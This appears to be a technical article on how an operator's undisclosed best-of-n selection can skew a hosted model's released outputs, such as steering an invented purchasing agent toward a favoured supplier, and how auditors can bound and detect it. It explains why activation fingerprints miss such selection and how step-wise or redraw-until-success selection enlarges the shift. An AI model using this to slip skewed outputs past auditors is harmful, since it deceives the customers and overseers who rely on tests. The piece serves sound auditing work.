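# How far best-of-n selection can shift an honest model's outputs, and how to detect it

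## What the operator can do and what the auditor knows

Best-of-n selection changes a language model's output without changing the model. The operator, who runs the model, draws n independent answers to the same prompt, ranks them by some criterion and releases the highest-ranked one. This is possible because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a random draw picks one, and the two steps repeat until the text ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. A model with its prompt and sampling settings therefore defines a probability distribution over texts, and every run is a new draw from it.

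Selection changes the mix of texts that are released without altering any individual text. This makes it hard to vouch for a deployed system, because a model can pass every test and run unmodified while the released outputs have an overall pattern that no test measured. The operator runs the model and releases outputs. The auditor checks those outputs against the reference model, which is the model and sampling settings that the operator says produced them.

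### An invented purchasing agent

The running example and its numbers are invented. A hospital group buys its supplies through an AI agent. For each order, the agent reads the suppliers' catalogues and writes an answer that names a supplier and quotes a price. The hospital knows which model the agent runs. An outside firm, the operator, hosts the agent and can have the model answer the same order several times before passing on one answer, which is the only one the hospital sees.

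Quoted prices vary from draw to draw because the agent may bundle quantities, delivery and extras differently each time. If the operator earns a commission on the value of the order, it releases the highest of the n quotes. Orders differ in size, so the auditor converts each price into a rank u, the fraction of the reference model's quotes for that order that would be lower. A quote with u = 0.9 is higher than 90% of the quotes the model would normally produce for that order. Under honest sampling, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if ties are rare enough to ignore.

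The operator could also have a different kind of target, such as the choice of supplier. The honest model recommends supplier A once in 1,000 answers. An operator who had a side deal with A would look for a candidate answer that recommends A and release it whenever there was one.

Real purchasing agents have such measurable habits. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had agents shop in a mock store with eight products per category, shuffled the positions and recorded what each agent bought. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%. Some stapler brands sold nothing. The shares also changed considerably when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and they depended on a product's position on the page. A figure like "once in 1,000" therefore applies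 only to one exact model version and one kind of prompt, and an auditor who takes it from a closely related version may accuse the wrong people.

### Why one output proves nothing

The auditor can't prove selection from a single recommendation of supplier A, because the honest model has a 63% chance of recommending A at least once in 1,000 orders. The auditor also can't find anything wrong with the text itself, because the reference model wrote it from the declared prompt with the declared settings.

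Checks built to catch other kinds of cheating also miss selection, because the selected output really did come from the model. Some verification schemes have the provider send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations with each output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not how the text was chosen. It gives the example of a provider that writes arbitrary text and fingerprints it afterwards. An operator who selects among the model's own outputs can skip that step, since each output already has a genuine fingerprint.

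The evidence of selection is in the pattern across many outputs. In the price example, suppose the operator releases the highest of four quotes. That quote falls below the model's median only if all four candidates do, which happens one time in 16, compared with half the time under honest sampling. A single quote above the median is consistent with both honest sampling and selection. Twenty in a row would happen about one time in a million with an honest operator, but more than a quarter of the time with one that selects.

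### Declared and undeclared selection

Most best-of-n selection is legitimate. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI describes it as perhaps the simplest way to optimize a model's output towards a goal. It adds that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers worked better than the company's reinforcement learning, and that picking the best of just four significantly increased human preference for the answers. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic reported a score of 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and compute equivalent to 256 independent samples. Anthropic disclosed the figure of 256 in the announcement and said that the deployed product did not include the method.

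Some products now use parallel compute or best-of-n sampling. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with parallel compute used when answering. The company generally applies the plain model's safety results to both, but evaluates the Pro setting separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex makes the selection more open. According to *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on the company's forum, its "Best-of-N" feature shows several responses to one task and lets the user choose. OpenAI also disclosed selection when it launched GPT-2, saying in a footnote to *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it had hand-chosen the sample texts and was engaging in "meta-cherry-picking".

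The hospital's operator selects outputs without disclosing it. Selection poses no special problem when the operator declares it and states n and the criterion, because an auditor can then work out the distribution the whole procedure should produce and check the outputs against it. A bare statement that "we use several samples" is much less useful. An operator that doesn't declare its selection lets everyone believe they are seeing ordinary draws. This is an offence even if the selected answers are good, because the tests the hospital relied on measured something other than the selected outputs.

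An operator can have a financial motive to steer customers quietly, and customers are bad at spotting it, so the hospital could not rely on its buyers to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an e-book through either a search engine or a chat agent, with a random fifth of the catalogue secretly sponsored. Readers picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when the search engine ranked those books higher, and 61.2% of the time when the chat agent was instructed to promote them. Only 22.3% of the readers using that agent reported noticing any bias. When the agent was also instructed to conceal its intent, readers picked a sponsored book 40.7% of the time, and 14.6% noticed bias. These instructions changed the model's distribution directly, so the experiment does not estimate how far selection could shift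 readers' choices.

### Measuring the shift

The auditor compares two distributions over the same texts, the honest one and the one that selection produces. A text's likelihood ratio is its probability under selection divided by its probability under honest sampling. A ratio above 1 means that selection makes the text more likely.

Suppose the honest agent recommends supplier B half the time and supplier C half the time for a routine order of gloves. The operator prefers B, so it draws two answers and releases one that names B if it has one. It releases C only when both draws give C, so the released answer names B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25. The likelihood ratio of released to honest answers is therefore 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C.

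The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) condenses these ratios into one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken over the outputs that selection actually releases:

KL = 0.75 × ln(1.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 ≈ 0.13 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. If the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use the same fair-coin case to show how the divergence changes as n grows. With ten draws, the operator gets B in all but one of the 1,024 possible sequences, and the divergence rises to 0.69 nats. It cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for a fair coin. The divergence can be larger when the model has many possible outputs, but its upper limit still grows only with the logarithm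 of n.

KL divergence adds across independent orders, which makes it a natural measure of how fast an auditor's evidence accumulates. If each order contributes 0.13 nats, 100 independent orders contribute 13 nats.

Total variation distance is the largest gap between an event's probability with and without selection, across all events one could name in advance. In the glove order it is 0.25, the gap for "the answer names B". For any rule the auditor applies to a single output, the chance of catching a selecting operator exceeds the chance of accusing an honest one by at most this distance. The distance also caps how far selection can move the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this property to control win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model's answers win.

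Whether a shift looks large can depend on the measure, most of all for rare outcomes. Suppose selection raises supplier A from 1 answer in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and leaves the other answers in their old proportions. The likelihood ratio for A is 10, but the total variation distance is only 0.009. The KL divergence is about 0.014 nats, roughly a ninth of the divergence produced by the operator's mild preference between two glove suppliers. An auditor who looks only at the overall distance between distributions could overlook a tenfold increase in the outcome somebody paid for.

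### False alarms and power

Any rule for accusing an operator will sometimes produce false accusations and sometimes miss real selection. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the rule accuses an honest operator. Power is the chance that it catches an operator who is selecting outputs, and it is always defined for a particular kind and strength of selection.

Suppose the auditor examines m = 100 answers and accuses the operator if supplier A appears at least twice. The probability of wrongly accusing an honest operator is 0.46%, so an auditor who applied this rule to 1,000 honest operators would accuse about five of them. Against an operator that has lifted A to 1 in 100, the power is 26%, so the auditor would miss the manipulation about three times in four. If the auditor instead examines m = 1,000 answers and accuses at five or more appearances, the false-alarm rate falls slightly, to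 0.36%, and the power against the same operator rises to 97%.

Karvonen and colleagues face the same constraint when they test for wrong weights or settings. A single token typically carries too little signal for a reliable decision, so they pool the scores of many tokens. An auditor looking for selection among whole answers has to pool answers, which arrive far more slowly than tokens.

### What the auditor holds

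An ordinary customer is in a weak position. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, starts from the observation that the client of a hosted model "receives text and nothing else". The auditor here has more to work with:

- The weights of the reference model. With these the auditor can compute the probability of any released text and draw as many honest answers as the budget allows, which is how one finds out that A comes up once in 1,000.
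- The declared sampling settings. These include the temperature, which governs how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and the cut-offs known as top-k and top-p, which exclude unlikely ones. A small change in any of them changes the honest distribution.
- The m released outputs, together with the full prompts behind them. Without the prompts the auditor cannot say what the honest model would have done.
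- Perhaps a log of the random seeds, the numbers that fix each draw. A log helps only if the operator could not pick the seeds, because, as Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009), in *CSAR*, warned about randomized systems in general, a dishonest party could "choose seeds strategically".

In Karvonen and colleagues' setup, the provider promises to follow a specification that covers almost the same things: architecture and weights, numerical precision, temperature, top-p, top-k and seed. If the specification omitted the seed, a best-of-n operator would comply with every item on every draw.

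Even an auditor who has the full weights cannot compute the honest distribution exactly. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is, and because of rounding, different orders give slightly different results. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same model and software, with sampling randomness turned off, produced 80 different texts. For now it is simplest to treat the honest distribution as exactly known.

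The auditor doesn't see the discarded candidates, and so can't observe n directly. The auditor may also have to guess the selection criterion. The operator might apply selection to every order or only to the large ones.

The auditor first estimates how many candidates, n, the operator could have drawn for each answer, given what computing costs and how quickly the replies arrive. A limit on n limits how large the shift can be, both overall and for a rare event such as the choice of supplier A. The auditor then chooses a test based on the size and kind of shift possible and on whatever they know about the selection criterion. With a test chosen, the auditor can work out how many outputs it needs and whether the hospital will ever place that many orders.

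## How large the shift can be for a given number of candidates

An auditor who knows n, or an upper limit on it, can calculate the largest shift selection could produce, even without knowing what the operator was selecting for. The calculation is easiest in the price example, where the operator releases the highest of n quotes, but the result applies to every way of choosing among n candidates.

### The highest of n ranks

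An honest quote has a rank below some value t with probability t. The highest of n quotes has a rank below t only if all n quotes do, and the draws are independent, so the probability is tⁿ. Differentiating tⁿ gives the density of the released rank, which describes how thickly released quotes cluster around each value:

density at u = n·u^(n−1)

The honest density is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the likelihood ratio of a quote with rank u. With four candidates the ratio is 4u³. A quote at the top of the honest range becomes four times as likely, a quote at the median half as likely, and a quote at rank 0.1 only 1/250 as likely. The ratio passes 1 at about u = 0.63, so selection makes the top 37% of quotes more likely and the rest less likely.

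The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the released quotes:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du

The logarithm splits into ln n, which is constant, and (n−1)·ln u. That leaves the average of ln u over the released ranks. Integration by parts turns this average into −∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du, which is −1/n. Hence:

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

| Candidates n | KL divergence (nats) | Average rank of the released quote |
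|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.99998 |

Once n is large, multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds only about 2.3 nats of divergence. As a rough explanation, OpenAI's post on the mathematics of best-of-n compares the method to sampling only from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a divergence of exactly ln n. But n draws don't always include one from the top 1/n. The chance that they do is 75% for two draws and falls towards 63% as n grows, which is why the actual divergence is lower than ln n by (n−1)/n.

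The average rank in the last column is n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues explain this by imagining n+1 honest draws, n for the operator and one for a rival. The rival's draw is the highest with probability 1/(n+1), so the operator has the highest draw with probability n/(n+1).

### From an equation to an upper bound

For several years researchers treated the formula as exact. An early statement appears in a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which tested best-of-n with n as high as 2,048 and compared it with reinforcement learning. The footnote gives the formula without proof, as a way to calculate how far selection had moved from the original model. OpenAI's 2022 post called the formula exact provided that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has a positive probability.

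Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, their study of what happens when one optimizes too hard against a learned score. They fitted a curve relating true quality to KL divergence using n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested its predictions with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Every text a language model can write has positive probability, so the model's distribution consists entirely of point masses. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound in this case. In their fair-coin example, which matches the glove order, the formula gives 0.19 nats for two draws instead of the true 0.13, 1.40 for ten draws and 5.91 for 1,000. The true value stays below ln 2 because an operator who already has an answer naming supplier B gains nothing from drawing more.

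The proof places all possible outputs along the line from 0 to 1 in order of score, giving each a segment as long as its honest probability. In the glove order, C occupies the half from 0 to 0.5 and B the half from 0.5 to 1. An honest draw amounts to picking a random point on the line and reading off the output that owns it. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the highest. An output whose segment runs from F⁻ to F therefore has probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ under selection, and its likelihood ratio is:

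(Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ) / (F − F⁻)

For supplier B with two draws, this is (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5, as before. The expression is the average of n·u^(n−1) over the output's segment. Averaging evens out the ratios, which can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) derives the same ratio for when different texts have the same score and the operator picks among the tied candidates at random. F − F⁻ is then the total probability of drawing a text with that score.

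The formula is nearly exact when repeated texts are unlikely among the candidates. If no output has an honest probability above δ and no two outputs share a score, Beirami and colleagues prove that the true divergence lies within 2n(n−1)δ of the formula's value. The error is therefore guaranteed to be small only when n²δ is small. If the most likely letter the purchasing agent could write has a probability of one in a million, the error is at most 0.0002 nats for ten candidates and 0.02 for 100. For 1,000 candidates the bound rises to almost 2 nats, which is too loose to be much help.

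This condition usually holds for long letters but often fails for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already gave a value well above the true one at around 20 candidates. The divergence can also level off and then rise again as n grows. In one of their constructed examples, there are five possible outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off early and climbs again only when n approaches 10,000 and the operator begins to find the best output.

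The formula is inaccurate when the criterion is coarse, even if the wording varies. If an operator cares only whether a letter names B, and picks at random among those that do, thousands of different letters are tied, and the divergence is the same as for the coin.

An auditor with the model's weights can get a closer figure. Let ε be the honest probability of the top-ranked output. Beirami and colleagues prove that, without ties, the divergence is at most:

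(1−ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε)ⁿ] · ln([1−(1−ε)ⁿ]/ε)

For the glove order with ten draws, this gives 0.687 nats, while the true value is 0.685. The auditor will rarely know which output ranks highest, so Beirami and colleagues suggest using the probability of each released output instead and averaging the results. They conjecture that this average is still an upper bound. Tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests are consistent with the conjecture, but it has not been proved.

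An auditor who only needs an upper bound can safely use ln n − (n−1)/n, even if they mistake it for the exact value. The mistake matters if they use the formula to predict how quickly evidence will build up, because the evidence may build up much more slowly. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) both use the corrected version, which is an inequality.

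### Total variation and chi-squared

Beirami and colleagues' proof assumes a finite number of possible outputs and no tied scores. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a proof that needs neither assumption. The new proof starts with n draws from an exponential distribution. A suitable non-decreasing function can convert these draws into scores with any distribution, and because the function preserves order, the highest draw becomes the highest score.

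The divergence between the highest of n exponential draws and a single draw is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n. By the data processing inequality, putting two distributions through the same process can't increase the divergence between them. This applies to converting the draws into scores and the scores into texts, so the divergence between the released texts and honest ones is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. It equals that bound when the conversions lose no information, as happens when scores are continuous and every text has its own score.

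This proof also works for other measures of the gap between distributions. For total variation distance, Mroueh's bound is:

(1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1))

The largest gap in any event's probability is 0.25 for two candidates, 0.47 for four, 0.70 for ten and 0.945 for 100. In the price example with four candidates, this gap occurs for the event "the quote is in the top 37%", whose probability rises from 37% to 84%. An auditor who sees only one quote therefore cannot make the chance of catching this operator more than 47 percentage points higher than the chance of accusing an honest one.

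The chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1, taken over honest outputs. Its bound is:

(n−1)² / (2n−1)

The chi-squared divergence is 0.33 for two candidates, 1.29 for four, 4.26 for ten and about 49 for 100. It grows roughly as n/2, much faster than the KL divergence, because it squares the ratio of new to original probability, which gives great weight to the few top outputs whose ratio is close to n.

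By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, selection can't move the average of any quantity by more than the square root of the chi-squared divergence times that quantity's standard deviation under the honest model. If the quotes for an order have a standard deviation of $500, an operator choosing among four can raise the average price of such orders by at most 1.134 × $500, or about $567. This limit is loose for large n. If the quotes follow a normal distribution, a bound that Mroueh derives from the KL divergence allows a shift of only 2.7 standard deviations for 100 candidates, compared with 7.0 under the chi-squared bound.

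### A ceiling for every selection rule

Choosing one of n independent samples can make any event at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove this as a lemma in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, which studies how many samples from one distribution it takes to imitate another. The bound holds however the choice depends on the samples, so it applies whether an operator ranks the candidates by a fixed score, asks an employee to pick, lets another model compare them, or changes the criterion every day.

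Let p be the honest model's probability of some event, such as recommending supplier A. The released answer recommends A only if, for some j, candidate j recommends A and the operator picks candidate j. For any particular j, the probability of both is at most p, because candidate j recommends A with probability p. The probability that this happens for at least one of the n candidates is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), so the probability of releasing a recommendation of A is at most n·p.

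Independence gives a slightly lower limit. The operator can release a recommendation of A only if at least one candidate contains one, and all n candidates lack one with probability (1−p)ⁿ. So the released probability is at most:

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

The operator reaches this limit by releasing a recommendation of A whenever at least one candidate makes it. For rare events, the two limits are nearly equal. With p = 1 in 1,000 and ten candidates, they are 0.996% and 1%. For common events, only the lower limit is useful. An event that happens half the time can reach 75% with two candidates, while the factor-of-n limit is 100%.

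Suppression has no such ceiling. The operator must release a feature when all n candidates have it, so its probability can't fall below pⁿ, but pⁿ can be a tiny fraction of p. Suppose the honest agent mentions a cheaper alternative in 30% of its letters. An operator with four candidates can cut that to 0.8%, a 37-fold reduction. An auditor who only checks whether supplier A comes up too often would miss this change.

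### Why ranking is the extreme case

The limit 1−(1−p)ⁿ applies to one event at a time, and an operator with a different target would use a different rule. But a single ranking by a score without ties reaches the limit for a whole series of events: for every p, the released output falls in the top fraction p of the model's outputs by score with probability exactly 1−(1−p)ⁿ. No other rule can concentrate the released outputs more heavily on the ones it favours, so the KL bound for ranking holds for every rule.

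To prove this, take any selection rule and sort the possible outputs by the likelihood ratio that the rule gives them, from lowest to highest. Let v be an output's position in this order, from 0 to 1, and let g(v) be its likelihood ratio. If the operator had instead ranked the outputs in this same order and released the highest of n, the ratio would have been h(v) = n·v^(n−1). Then:

∫ g·ln g dv ≤ ∫ h·ln g dv ≤ ∫ h·ln h dv

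The left integral is the KL divergence of the arbitrary rule, and the right integral is ln n − (n−1)/n. The left-hand inequality holds because ln g never decreases along the order and ranking puts at least as much probability above any cut-off as the arbitrary rule does. The right-hand inequality holds because the difference between its two sides is the KL divergence between ranking and the arbitrary rule, which is never negative.

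The bound therefore covers an operator who chooses partly at random, perhaps to make selection harder to notice. One such method is soft best-of-n, in which the operator picks each candidate with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) discusses a limit on the resulting divergence that depends only on n and the range of the scores. If the best possible candidate is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the worst, the divergence stays below 0.98 nats even with 100 candidates, whereas always picking the highest-scoring candidate could produce 3.62 nats.

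The KL bound doesn't replace the limit for a particular event, such as a recommendation of supplier A. Gao and colleagues point out that an extremely small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour while the KL divergence stays small.

### What the bounds assume

The bounds hold only if the n candidates are independent, the reference model is unaltered and n is fixed. They weaken in different ways when an operator breaks these conditions.

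An operator who controls the random numbers can spread the candidates out instead of drawing them independently. Suppose a single random number decides which supplier the agent names, and A comes up when the number falls in a particular quarter of the range. Four independent draws have a 68% chance of including A. Four evenly spaced numbers with a random starting point always include it exactly once, although each looks like an honest draw on its own. The factor-of-n ceiling still holds, because the union bound doesn't require independence. But the limit 1−(1−p)ⁿ fails, and the KL bound rises to ln n, because the log-likelihood ratio cannot exceed ln n. For four candidates, the bound rises from 0.64 to 1.39 nats.

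If the candidates were perfectly spread by score, the operator could always release an output from the top 1/n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* shows that, among all distributions with likelihood ratios of at most M, releasing only from the top 1/M gives the highest average score, so the operator could do no better.

The number of candidates, n, limits only the shift away from the model that generated them. If the operator adds a sentence to the prompt or raises the temperature, the candidates no longer come from the reference model. If the alteration makes supplier A five times as likely, and the operator then chooses among four candidates, A could become up to 20 times as likely as under the reference model.

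Instead of fixing n, the operator could keep drawing until a candidate passes a threshold, a method that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a single draw passes with probability w, the operator needs 1/w draws on average and the KL divergence is ln(1/w). An average of four draws therefore produces 1.39 nats, more than twice the shift that exactly four draws allow. With no limit on the number of draws, the operator could recommend supplier A on every order, using an average of 1,000 draws per order.

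A version of the factor-of-n ceiling still holds here, with the average number of draws in place of n. As long as the operator's decision to stop depends only on the candidates it has already seen, the expected number of candidates recommending A is p times the average number of draws, and the chance of releasing such a candidate can't be higher than that. If the operator shares its draw counts, the auditor can also estimate the divergence of rewind-and-repeat directly. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence equals the average of the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), where M is the number of the candidate the operator accepts. The sum is zero when the operator accepts the first candidate.

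It therefore matters whether the auditor's figure for n is a maximum or an average. A deadline for each reply limits the maximum number of draws, and all the bounds for independent draws hold with that maximum as n, because stopping early is equivalent to drawing the remaining candidates and ignoring them. A limit on the operator's total computing bill restricts only the average over all orders, so the operator can spend its draws unevenly. With an average of four draws per order, it could run nine orders out of ten honestly, with one draw each, and draw 31 candidates for the tenth. On that tenth order, supplier A could be almost 31 times as likely as under the honest model.

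## How often a rare outcome can be made to appear

An operator with a side deal who picks from n samples can release a recommendation of supplier A at most 1 − (1−p)ⁿ of the time, where p is the chance that a single sample recommends A, here 1 in 1,000. The table shows this limit for A and for more and less common outcomes.

| Honest probability | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 3,000 candidates |
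|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 (supplier A) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.30% |

The operator needs 693 candidates per order to get A into half of the released answers. Outcomes much rarer than 1/n stay rare, because the operator can't release something the model didn't write. While n·p is well below 1, each extra candidate adds about p to the probability that the released answer has the outcome. The gains shrink as n·p grows, because many of the extra candidates go to orders where the operator already has a letter naming A.

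An outcome that is rare on each order may still turn up over a year. If the hospital places 10,000 orders, a one-in-a-million outcome has a 1% chance of appearing at least once under honest sampling. With ten candidates per order, the model writes 100,000 letters, and the operator has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one with that outcome to release.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one harmful answer appeared for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Someone choosing among the 10,000 answers could have released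 a harmful one for each request that produced any, without changing the model.

### Why KL divergence misleads about rare outcomes

Raising recommendations of A tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, requires about ten candidates but produces a KL divergence of only 0.014 nats. The divergence is small because so few letters name A. Those letters contribute 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023 nats, and the slight fall in the share of all other letters subtracts 0.009. An auditor who measured 0.014 nats and solved ln n − (n−1)/n = 0.014 for n would get about 1.2 and conclude that there had been almost no selection.

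KL can also make a rare outcome look far more exposed than it is. Ten candidates produce at most 1.40 nats. Suppose the auditor knew only this limit and wanted to know how high an event could rise. If selection moves an event from probability p to q, the divergence is at least

q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p))

because sorting all texts into "event" and "no event" can't increase it. The right-hand column below shows the largest q that keeps this expression within 1.40 nats.

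| Honest probability | Highest rate with ten candidates | Highest rate under a KL limit of 1.40 nats alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10% | 21% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 13% |

With n = 10, the KL limit alone would allow a one-in-a-million event to appear in 13% of answers, which is about 13,000 times too high. KL divergence is an average over answers, and making the event 130,000 times as likely adds ln 130,000 ≈ 11.8 nats only on the 13% of answers where it occurs. The factor-of-n ceiling rules this out because it applies to every output separately. Reaching 13% would take about 139,000 candidates.

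Block and Polyanskiy's results on using samples from a source distribution to imitate a target distribution also show that two targets with the same KL divergence from the source can require very different numbers of candidates. If no output is more than M times as likely under the target as under the source, one can accept each candidate with a probability equal to its likelihood ratio (target over source) divided by M. The chance of accepting none of n candidates is then at most e^(−n/M). If only the KL divergence is known, the number of candidates needed can grow exponentially with the divergence divided by the tolerated error in total variation distance.

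For a named outcome, such as supplier A or a forbidden phrase, the auditor should use 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, or n·p if the candidates may not be independent or n is only an average. The chi-squared bound suits questions about averages, such as how far selection could raise the mean price. Total variation distance limits what a single output can reveal. KL divergence, calculated for the selection the auditor suspects, measures how fast evidence builds up over many orders.

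The factor-of-n ceiling also gives a lower bound on n. If A's true rate among released answers is 5%, the operator must have drawn at least 50 candidates per order on average, or something other than selection has changed the distribution.

### What research on coverage adds

Most research on best-of-n is about getting better answers. Researchers ask how many candidates it takes to match some better distribution, and their results depend on coverage, the probability the base model already gives to the desired answers.

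*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by the likelihood ratio between the desired distribution and the base model, averaged over the desired answers. A high figure means poor coverage. For an operator who wants A on every order, each letter naming A has a ratio of 1,000, so the average is also 1,000. The paper's guarantee for best-of-n requires roughly this many candidates, times a logarithmic factor.

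They also give a stronger guarantee that uses the largest ratio, C, instead of the average. There, the loss from failing to find good answers shrinks like e^(−n/C). With C = 1,000, this is almost exactly 0.999ⁿ, the chance that none of n candidates names A.

The average and the largest ratio can differ greatly. Suppose an operator wants to raise a one-in-a-million outcome to one in 1,000 while keeping the other outcomes in proportion. The ratio is 1,000 for that outcome and just under 1 for the rest, which gives an average of about 2. By the average, the base model covers this target very well, and someone who cares about general quality would lose almost nothing if the rare outcome were missed. The largest ratio is the relevant measure for an auditor concerned with that specific outcome.

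Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows if the score is an imperfect measure of quality. More candidates mean more chances of finding an answer that the score overrates. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. This effect offers the hospital little protection, because an operator can read directly from a letter whether it names supplier A or what price it quotes, and doesn't need an imperfect score to select on either.

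*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* instead defines coverage as the share of desired answers whose likelihood ratio is at least M. It finds that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, for winning head-to-head comparisons. It also constructs cases in which every method of using the samples needs roughly M of them to match a target whose largest ratio is M, so a better selection rule would not help the operator in those cases.

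The same work proposes a variant in which the operator draws n candidates and releases a random one from the top n/M, which keeps the shift fixed as n grows. With 1,000 candidates and M = 10, the operator picks at random from the best 100, and no text becomes more than ten times as likely. An auditor who learns only that an operator draws 1,000 candidates therefore knows just the maximum possible shift.

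### Counting choices in a multi-step run

It's easy to get n wrong when an agent works in steps. Suppose the purchasing agent takes 20 steps per order, such as running a search or comparing two offers, and each step depends on the ones before it. The operator could draw four complete runs and keep one. Or it could draw four versions of the first step, keep one, draw four versions of the next step from there, and so on. Either way the model generates 80 steps, so the two methods take about the same amount of computation.

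Selection at every step can shift a model's outputs much further than selection among complete runs. Selecting one of four complete runs makes any given run at most four times as likely. Selecting one of four candidates at every step can make each step up to four times as likely given the steps before it, and these factors multiply. Over 20 steps, a complete run can become up to 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, times as likely.

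Beirami and colleagues prove that when selection happens at each step, the KL divergence is at most the average number of steps times the usual bound for one choice. For 20 steps with four candidates each, this bound is 20 × 0.636, or about 12.7 nats. Selecting the best of four complete runs has a bound of 0.64 nats, and that bound reaches 12.7 nats only when selecting from about 900,000 runs.

How much selecting among candidates at each step helps supplier A depends on which steps determine the recommendation. If a single step determines it, four candidates at that step raise the probability of A from 0.1% to 0.4%, the same as selecting among four complete runs. But suppose the agent recommends A only if all 20 steps favor A, and each does so independently with a probability of about 71%. Without selection, the probability of A is again 1 in 1,000. With four candidates at each step, the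 chance that a given step favors A rises to 99.3%, and the chance that all 20 do rises to 86%. An operator selecting among complete runs would need about 2,000 of them to match this.

In practice the operator has to recognise early which version of a step makes A more likely, and poor guesses would lose much of the advantage. The KL bound holds no matter how good the guesses are.

The operator can do the same within a single letter by generating it in blocks of tokens and choosing among several continuations for each block. Beirami and colleagues note that this generally achieves similar trade-offs between score and divergence with a tenth as many candidates. At the extreme, an operator could draw two options for every token of a 500-token letter. This is only twice as many tokens as an honest operator would draw, but the KL bound would be 500 × 0.193, or about 97 nats. The actual divergence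 is lower wherever the next token is nearly certain, because both draws are usually the same.

If an operator says only that it uses "best of four", an auditor can't calculate the largest possible likelihood ratio. The auditor also needs to know at how many points the operator can reject a draw and try again. The largest possible ratio is the product of the number of options at each of those points, multiplied by the number of finished runs if the operator also chooses among several.

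### Redrawing until satisfied, and what limits n

An operator that redraws until a letter names A succeeds on every order, with an average of 1,000 draws and a divergence of −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats. An operator that always draws exactly 1,000 candidates gets A on only 63% of orders, because it keeps drawing on some orders after A has come up and stops on others before it does.

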